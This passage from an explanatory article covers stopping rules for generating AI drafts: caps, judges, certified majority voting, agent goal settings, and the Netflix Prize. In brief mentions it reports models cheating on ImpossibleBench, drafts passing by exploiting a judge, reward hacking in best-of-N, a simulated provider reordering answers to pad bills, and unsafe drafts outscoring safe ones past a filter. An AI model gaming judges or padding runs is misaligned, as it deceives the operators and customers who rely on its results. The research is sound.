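Delivering the best draft uses work that the operator has already paid for. In the exponential example, the drafts delivered at the cap have an average quality of 2.4, so they are still useful. But the mark helps only if it is still attached when the summary reaches the committee. Delivering these drafts also gives up the guarantee from conformal calibration.

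Declining preserves that guarantee but wastes the drafts. If an empty result is worth nothing, declining lowers the net value in the example from 2.8 to 1.9. It can still be the right choice when a poor summary is worse than none, for example because it would lead the committee to reject a good application. Letting an agent decline also gives it an honest way to stop, which greatly reduced cheating by some models in ImpossibleBench.

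Referral usually gives the best result, but it takes a person's time, and how much depends on how hard the tasks are. At a pass rate of 5 percent and a cap of 20 drafts per application, a charity with 100 applications should expect to write about 36 summaries by hand. If the applications are harder and only one draft in 400 passes, the number rises to about 95. An operator with enough staff to write only ten can't rely on referral without knowing roughly what the pass rate will be.

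The cost of a failed run also helps to set the cap. If the operator knew the pass rate, there would be no reason to stop after a certain number of failures, because each new draft would be as likely to pass as the first. A cap makes sense partly because the operator doesn't know the rate, and each failure is evidence that it is low. Suppose that, before the run, every pass rate from 0 to 100 percent seems equally likely. After $n$ failures, the next draft passes with probability $1/(n+2)$. If a draft costs 20 cents and a referral costs $10, another draft is worth its price as long as

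$$\frac{10}{n+2} > 0.20$$

The system should therefore stop after 48 failures, when the estimated pass rate is 2 percent. If 0.5 percent of drafts pass by exploiting the judge, about a quarter of passes at that point would be exploits, so an operator who doubts the judge should set a lower cap.

### Stopping settings in agent products

Most current agent products combine a goal with at least one other way to stop. Anthropic's *Define outcomes* documentation describes a revision process with a quality threshold and a cap on rounds. The user describes a result, such as a spreadsheet with a financial model of the retailer Costco, and supplies a rubric. The `max_iterations` setting limits the number of rounds to 3 by default and 20 at most. According to Agentic AI's *Claude Managed Agents*, a third-party guide, a separate grader gives feedback on each criterion, and the agent revises its work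 until the grader accepts it or it reaches the limit.

The grader works in its own context, which should reduce the inflation that Pan and colleagues found when a judge could see earlier rounds. A separate context doesn't prevent false passes from repeated judging, which become more likely as the user raises the limit on rounds. Work is less likely to pass by luck when the grader checks facts. In an example from *Outcomes* (Nowicki and Bhat, 2026), the agent writes a research brief with citations, and the grader opens every link and compares every quotation with its source.

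Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* describes a use of the feature for ordinary writing. A tool called Spiral scores drafts against editorial principles and the user's own style, and returns only those that clear the bar. Anthropic is describing its own customer, and the account doesn't show whether readers prefer the drafts that pass.

The `/goal` command in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, also uses a separate judge. Anthropic's *Keep Claude working toward a goal* explains that a small, fast model checks after every turn whether the agent has met the user's condition. The run ends when the condition is met, when the judge finds it impossible, or when an error occurs that the user has to fix. The "impossible" verdict lets a run on a hopeless task end without a false pass or a long search.

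OpenAI's programming agent, Codex, relies more on its own judgment and, like Bostrom's paperclip maker, has to decide for itself when it has succeeded. According to OpenAI's *Prompting*, Codex uses the text of the goal both as its starting prompt and as the criteria for deciding whether the task is complete. Another OpenAI guide says the agent stops when it is "confident it has reached the stopping condition". OpenAI's *Using Goals in Codex* advises users to name the test, benchmark or other evidence that will prove success, and to state what should happen if success is not yet reachable.

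Codex also distinguishes a finished goal from an exhausted budget. Vaughan's *Codex CLI /goal* (2026) lists five states for a goal: pursuing, paused, achieved, unmet and budget-limited. A goal becomes "unmet" when something outside the agent's control blocks it, and "budget-limited" when its tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes) run out. Shi's *codex source dive goals* reports that at the budget's limit the software prompts the agent to start no new work and to summarize its attempts, the evidence, the obstacles and the best next step. In Shi's example, the agent has cut the delay at an online checkout from 180 to 130 milliseconds when the budget runs out, but has not reached its target. The user can then decide whether 130 is good enough.

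### Stopping when the answers agree

When several drafts can give exactly the same answer, the system can stop when enough of them agree instead of relying on a score. If nine of the first ten solutions to a mathematics problem give the answer 42, more drafts probably won't change which answer is most common. But checking for agreement after every draft is another case of optional stopping, so a convincing majority may eventually appear by chance.

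Singh and Chowdhury (2026), in *Sequential Anytime Valid Tests for Efficient Inference-Time Alignment*, propose a rule that remains valid under continuous checking. It certifies an answer only when there is strong evidence that the generator would give that answer in more than half of all its drafts. The evidence takes the form of winnings from imaginary bets:

1. When an answer first appears, open an account for it with a balance of 1.
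2. Before each later draft, bet part of the balance, at even odds, that the draft will give that answer. The largest allowed bet is 80 percent of the balance.
3. Add the stake to the account if the draft gives the answer, and subtract it if not.
4. Stop when any account reaches its target, and certify that answer.

The target for the $j$-th answer to appear is $j(j+1)/\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the permitted error rate. With an error rate of 10 percent, the first answer needs a balance of 20, the second 60 and the third 120.

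If the generator gives an answer in half of its drafts or fewer, the bets on it break even at best. By a theorem called Ville's inequality, an account that starts at 1 in such a game has at most a 1-in-20 chance of ever reaching 20, however often somebody looks at it. The chances for all the possible answers add up to

$$\frac{1}{20}+\frac{1}{60}+\frac{1}{120}+\dots = \frac{1}{10}$$

A system can therefore check after every draft and stop at any point, while the chance of ever certifying an answer that lacks a majority stays at 10 percent or less.

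The reward model affects the size of each bet and the choice among drafts that give the winning answer. A bad reward model leads to bad bets, which delay certification but can't raise the chance of a false certification above the stated limit. None of the other stopping rules described so far protects the operator from a bad judge in this way, though the protection applies only to the claim that a majority exists.

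The number of drafts depends on how strongly the generator favors the answer. With the largest bets, each agreement multiplies the balance by 1.8, so seven identical answers in a row are enough. More generally, if the generator gives the answer with probability $\theta$, certification takes roughly

$$\frac{\log(1/\alpha)}{\theta\log(2\theta)+(1-\theta)\log(2(1-\theta))}$$

drafts. At an error rate of 10 percent, this is about 6 when $\theta$ is 0.9 and 114 when it is 0.6. The formula is accurate only for very small error rates, and real runs take somewhat longer. If the cap comes first, the system certifies nothing and uses a reward-weighted vote, which favors answers that many drafts share and that the reward model scores highly.

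Singh and Chowdhury tested several methods on 500 mathematics problems with the small model Qwen2.5-3B and the reward model ArmoRM.

| Method | Correct answers | Average drafts |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-32 | 71.4% | 32 |
| Best-of-512 | 69.8% | 512 |
| Reward-weighted vote, 512 drafts | 77.8% | 512 |
| Certified stopping, cap of 64 | 77.0% | 33 |
| Certified stopping, cap of 512 | 78.0% | 196 |
| Older sequential test, cap of 512 | 76.4% | 18 |

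With a cap of 512, certified stopping was 8.2 percentage points more accurate than best-of-512 and used 61.7 percent fewer drafts. The reward-weighted vote is almost as accurate without stopping early, so nearly all of the accuracy gain comes from voting, while certified stopping reduces the number of drafts. The older sequential test uses far fewer drafts than certified stopping and is only 1.6 points less accurate, but its error guarantee doesn't hold when the leading answer can change.

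Singh and Chowdhury attribute the fall in best-of-N's accuracy from 71.4 to 69.8 percent to reward hacking. The evidence for a real decline is thin, since the difference is eight problems out of 500, and accuracy fell and rose again between those two budgets. Still, the 480 extra drafts per problem brought no benefit.

A certificate shows agreement rather than correctness, so a generator that keeps giving the same wrong answer gets one quickly. With the cap of 512, the rule certified answers to 65.2 percent of the problems, and 94.5 percent of those were right. About 18 certified answers were wrong, even though the estimated rate of falsely certified majorities was close to zero. The overall result implies that only about 47 percent of the fallback answers to the other 174 problems were right. This gap in accuracy makes reaching the cap a useful signal for deciding which answers a person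 should check.

Raising the cap made certificates less reliable. With a cap of 24, certified answers were right 99.2 percent of the time. A longer run can certify answers that the generator favors only slightly, and those are more often wrong.

The method requires answers that software can match, so it doesn't work for essays or grant summaries. Two good summaries of the same application will almost never be identical. Programs are an intermediate case, because a system can run them on the same inputs and count those with the same outputs as agreeing.

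### When the provider counts the drafts

Many customers pay a provider for the drafts it generates, and the provider decides when to stop. Qiu, Artola Velasco and Gomez-Rodriguez (2026), in *Strategic Self-Consistency*, show that such a provider can profit from unnecessary drafts even if it publishes its stopping rule and every answer in the run.

Their method reorders the answers. Suppose the rule is to stop when any answer has appeared twice, and the first two answers are both A. An honest provider stops there. A dishonest provider generates a third answer, gets B, and reports A, B, A. If it then generates a fourth answer and gets C, it reports A, B, C, A. The customer sees nothing wrong, because the generator produced every reported answer and each reported sequence ends exactly where the published rule requires.

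The same trick is even easier with a quality bar. After a summary passes with a score of 8.2, the provider can keep generating summaries and list the failures as if they came before it, which makes the result look like an unlucky run. At a pass rate of 5 percent, the provider would write 19 failing drafts on average before the next pass, nearly doubling the bill.

Qiu and colleagues simulated the reordering method with stored answers from several language models. The simulated provider stopped adding answers before a statistical audit would flag the run. The auditor knew the method and used the most powerful test for it, but had to keep the chance of accusing an honest provider below 10 percent. With Llama-3.2-3B on AIME, a set of competition math problems, the median run had 5 extra answers, but the mean was 101 because a few runs had hundreds or thousands. On easier school problems, most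 runs had none. Harder questions leave more room for padding because the generator's answers vary more. Changing the strictness of the audit had little effect. The simulations show what a provider could do, but they are not evidence that any provider does it.

Padding is harder to hide across many runs than within one, because a customer can combine the evidence from hundreds of questions. This limits how often and how heavily a provider can overcharge. For models with public weights, special hardware or cryptographic proofs could show that the provider ran the agreed computation, but Qiu and colleagues note that this may be difficult or impossible for proprietary models.

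Customers can also prevent the provider from reordering drafts by requesting them one at a time and applying the stopping rule themselves, although each request adds some delay. With a fixed budget, the customer knows the bill in advance. A cap limits the overcharge to the unused part of the budget, which averages 7.2 drafts with a 5 percent pass rate and a cap of 20. A fixed price for each passing result would remove the provider's reason to pad, but would give it a reason to let weak drafts pass.

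### A safety bar, then the highest score

A rule can also set a bar for one quality and, within a budget, look for the best draft on another. The charity might want the best-written summary that reveals none of an applicant's medical details. The system would then write a fixed number of drafts, discard any that a safety model scores below the bar, and deliver the remaining draft with the highest quality score, or nothing if no drafts remain.

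*Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, 2026) shows how the errors of the two judges can combine. The safety model lets through some drafts it should have rejected, and the quality judge may then rank them above the safe ones. In the charity's case, a judge that rewards concrete detail could give its highest score to the summary whose medical details the filter missed.

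If 1 percent of drafts are unsafe but pass the filter and outscore every safe draft, the system delivers one of them in 63 percent of runs with 100 drafts and in over 99 percent of runs with 500. An accurate filter is therefore not enough if the few unsafe drafts it accepts get the highest quality scores.

To see how often this happens with real models, Wachi and colleagues had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct write 256 responses to each of 714 harmful or adversarial requests. Llama Guard 3, a safety model, filtered the responses, and one of two reward models ranked the rest. Another classifier, from the HarmBench benchmark, labeled which delivered responses were unsafe. The percentages are shares of the runs that delivered a response.

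| Reward model | Unsafe with 1 draft | Unsafe with 256 drafts | Only unsafe drafts passed | An unsafe draft outscored the safe ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beaver | 9.1% | 13.4% | 1.6% | 11.7% |
| Skywork V2 | 9.1% | 6.8% | 1.6% | 5.3% |

The last two columns split the results for 256 drafts and don't add up exactly because of rounding. The drafts and the filter were the same in both rows, so the whole difference comes from how the reward models ranked the drafts that passed. A larger budget made unsafe deliveries more common with Beaver and less common with Skywork.

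The filter's errors mattered more than the budget in this test. With a single draft and no ranking, 9.1 percent of the delivered responses were unsafe. Ranking 256 drafts with the worse reward model added about four percentage points. The exact rates depend on the HarmBench classifier, which also makes mistakes.

An operator can avoid the added risk by choosing at random among the drafts that pass, as a quantilizer does, but then loses the benefit of ranking them. Wachi and colleagues tested a compromise that favors high scores only to a limited degree, similar to the sloped bar that Huang and colleagues proposed. It limits how much a larger budget can raise the risk, but it isn't always safer than choosing the highest-scoring draft. With Skywork and 256 drafts, it delivered unsafe responses in 8.7 percent of cases, compared with 6.8 percent for that rule. A reward model that ranks safe drafts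 above unsafe ones helps correct the filter's mistakes, and limiting its influence reduces that help.

### The Netflix Prize

In October 2006, the film rental company Netflix offered $1 million for a better way to predict how its customers would rate films. The contest, one of the best known in machine learning, combined a bar with a budget in a different way, because reaching the bar started a countdown to the contest's end.

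The score was the root mean squared error (RMSE), which is found by squaring the difference between each predicted and actual rating, averaging the squares and taking the square root. Netflix's own system had an error of 0.9525, and the prize required an improvement of 10 percent, to 0.8572 or lower. The rules that Netflix (2006) published worked as follows:

1. Contestants predict about 2.8 million ratings that Netflix has withheld. Netflix scores one half, called the quiz set, in public and keeps the scores on the other half, the test set, secret.
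2. When a public score passes the bar, everyone has 30 more days to submit predictions.
3. After 30 days, the qualifying entry with the lowest error on the test set wins. If two entries tie, the earlier one wins.
4. If no entry qualifies, the contest reopens.

Contestants didn't know which ratings belonged to which half. According to Feuerverger, He and Khatri (2012), in *Statistical Significance of the Netflix Challenge*, this was to stop them from tuning their programs to the scores they received. The test set therefore provided the fresh final check that a revision loop needs. Netflix also limited how often contestants got feedback. The original rules allowed one submission a week, although a contestant's account in Engineering & Science, *Recommend a Movie, Win a Million Bucks*, describes one a day. Before Netflix paid the winner, judges checked that the winning program could have produced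 the predictions.

The contestant recalls an improvement of more than 8.5 percent within the first 18 months, but the remaining 1.5 percentage points took about 15 months more. Netflix also offered $50,000 each year for the best entry that improved on the previous best by at least 1 percent, and teams won this prize in 2007 and 2008. These yearly prizes played the same role as delivering the best draft marked as below the bar.

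On June 26, 2009, a team called BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos passed the bar on the quiz set, according to an email from Netflix that a reader quoted on Slashdot. Thirty days later, the team submitted its final entry, and a coalition called The Ensemble submitted its own 20 minutes later.

| Team | Error on the public quiz set | Error on the hidden test set |
|---|---|---|
| BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos | 0.8554 | 0.8567 (0.856704) |
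| The Ensemble | 0.8553 | 0.8567 (0.856714) |

The rules rounded errors to four decimal places, so the two entries tied on the hidden test set. BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos, with an improvement of 10.06 percent, won because it submitted its entry first. If Netflix had chosen the winner by public score, The Ensemble would have won. The two entries scored almost the same on both sets, so the hidden set was less useful for choosing between them than for confirming that both had passed the bar.

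The extra month gave other teams a chance to overtake the first team to reach the bar. That team still won, and its winning entry beat the 10 percent requirement by only 0.06 percentage points. A pure threshold rule would probably have given Netflix almost the same result a month earlier. Netflix couldn't have known this in advance, and the extra month added little to the nearly three years the contest had already taken.

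Netflix could easily have set the wrong bar. Feuerverger and colleagues write that 10 percent now appears to be close to the best anyone can achieve with this data, and credit Netflix with "fortuitous insight". A slightly higher bar might have kept the contest running until Netflix used its right to cancel it after October 2011.

For its next contest, Netflix planned to set a time budget instead of a target. IEEE Spectrum's *Million Dollar Netflix Prize Won* reported that the company would pay $500,000 to the leader after six months and the same amount to a later leader. Netflix cancelled the contest over legal concerns, after researchers had shown that some customers might be identifiable from its anonymous ratings.
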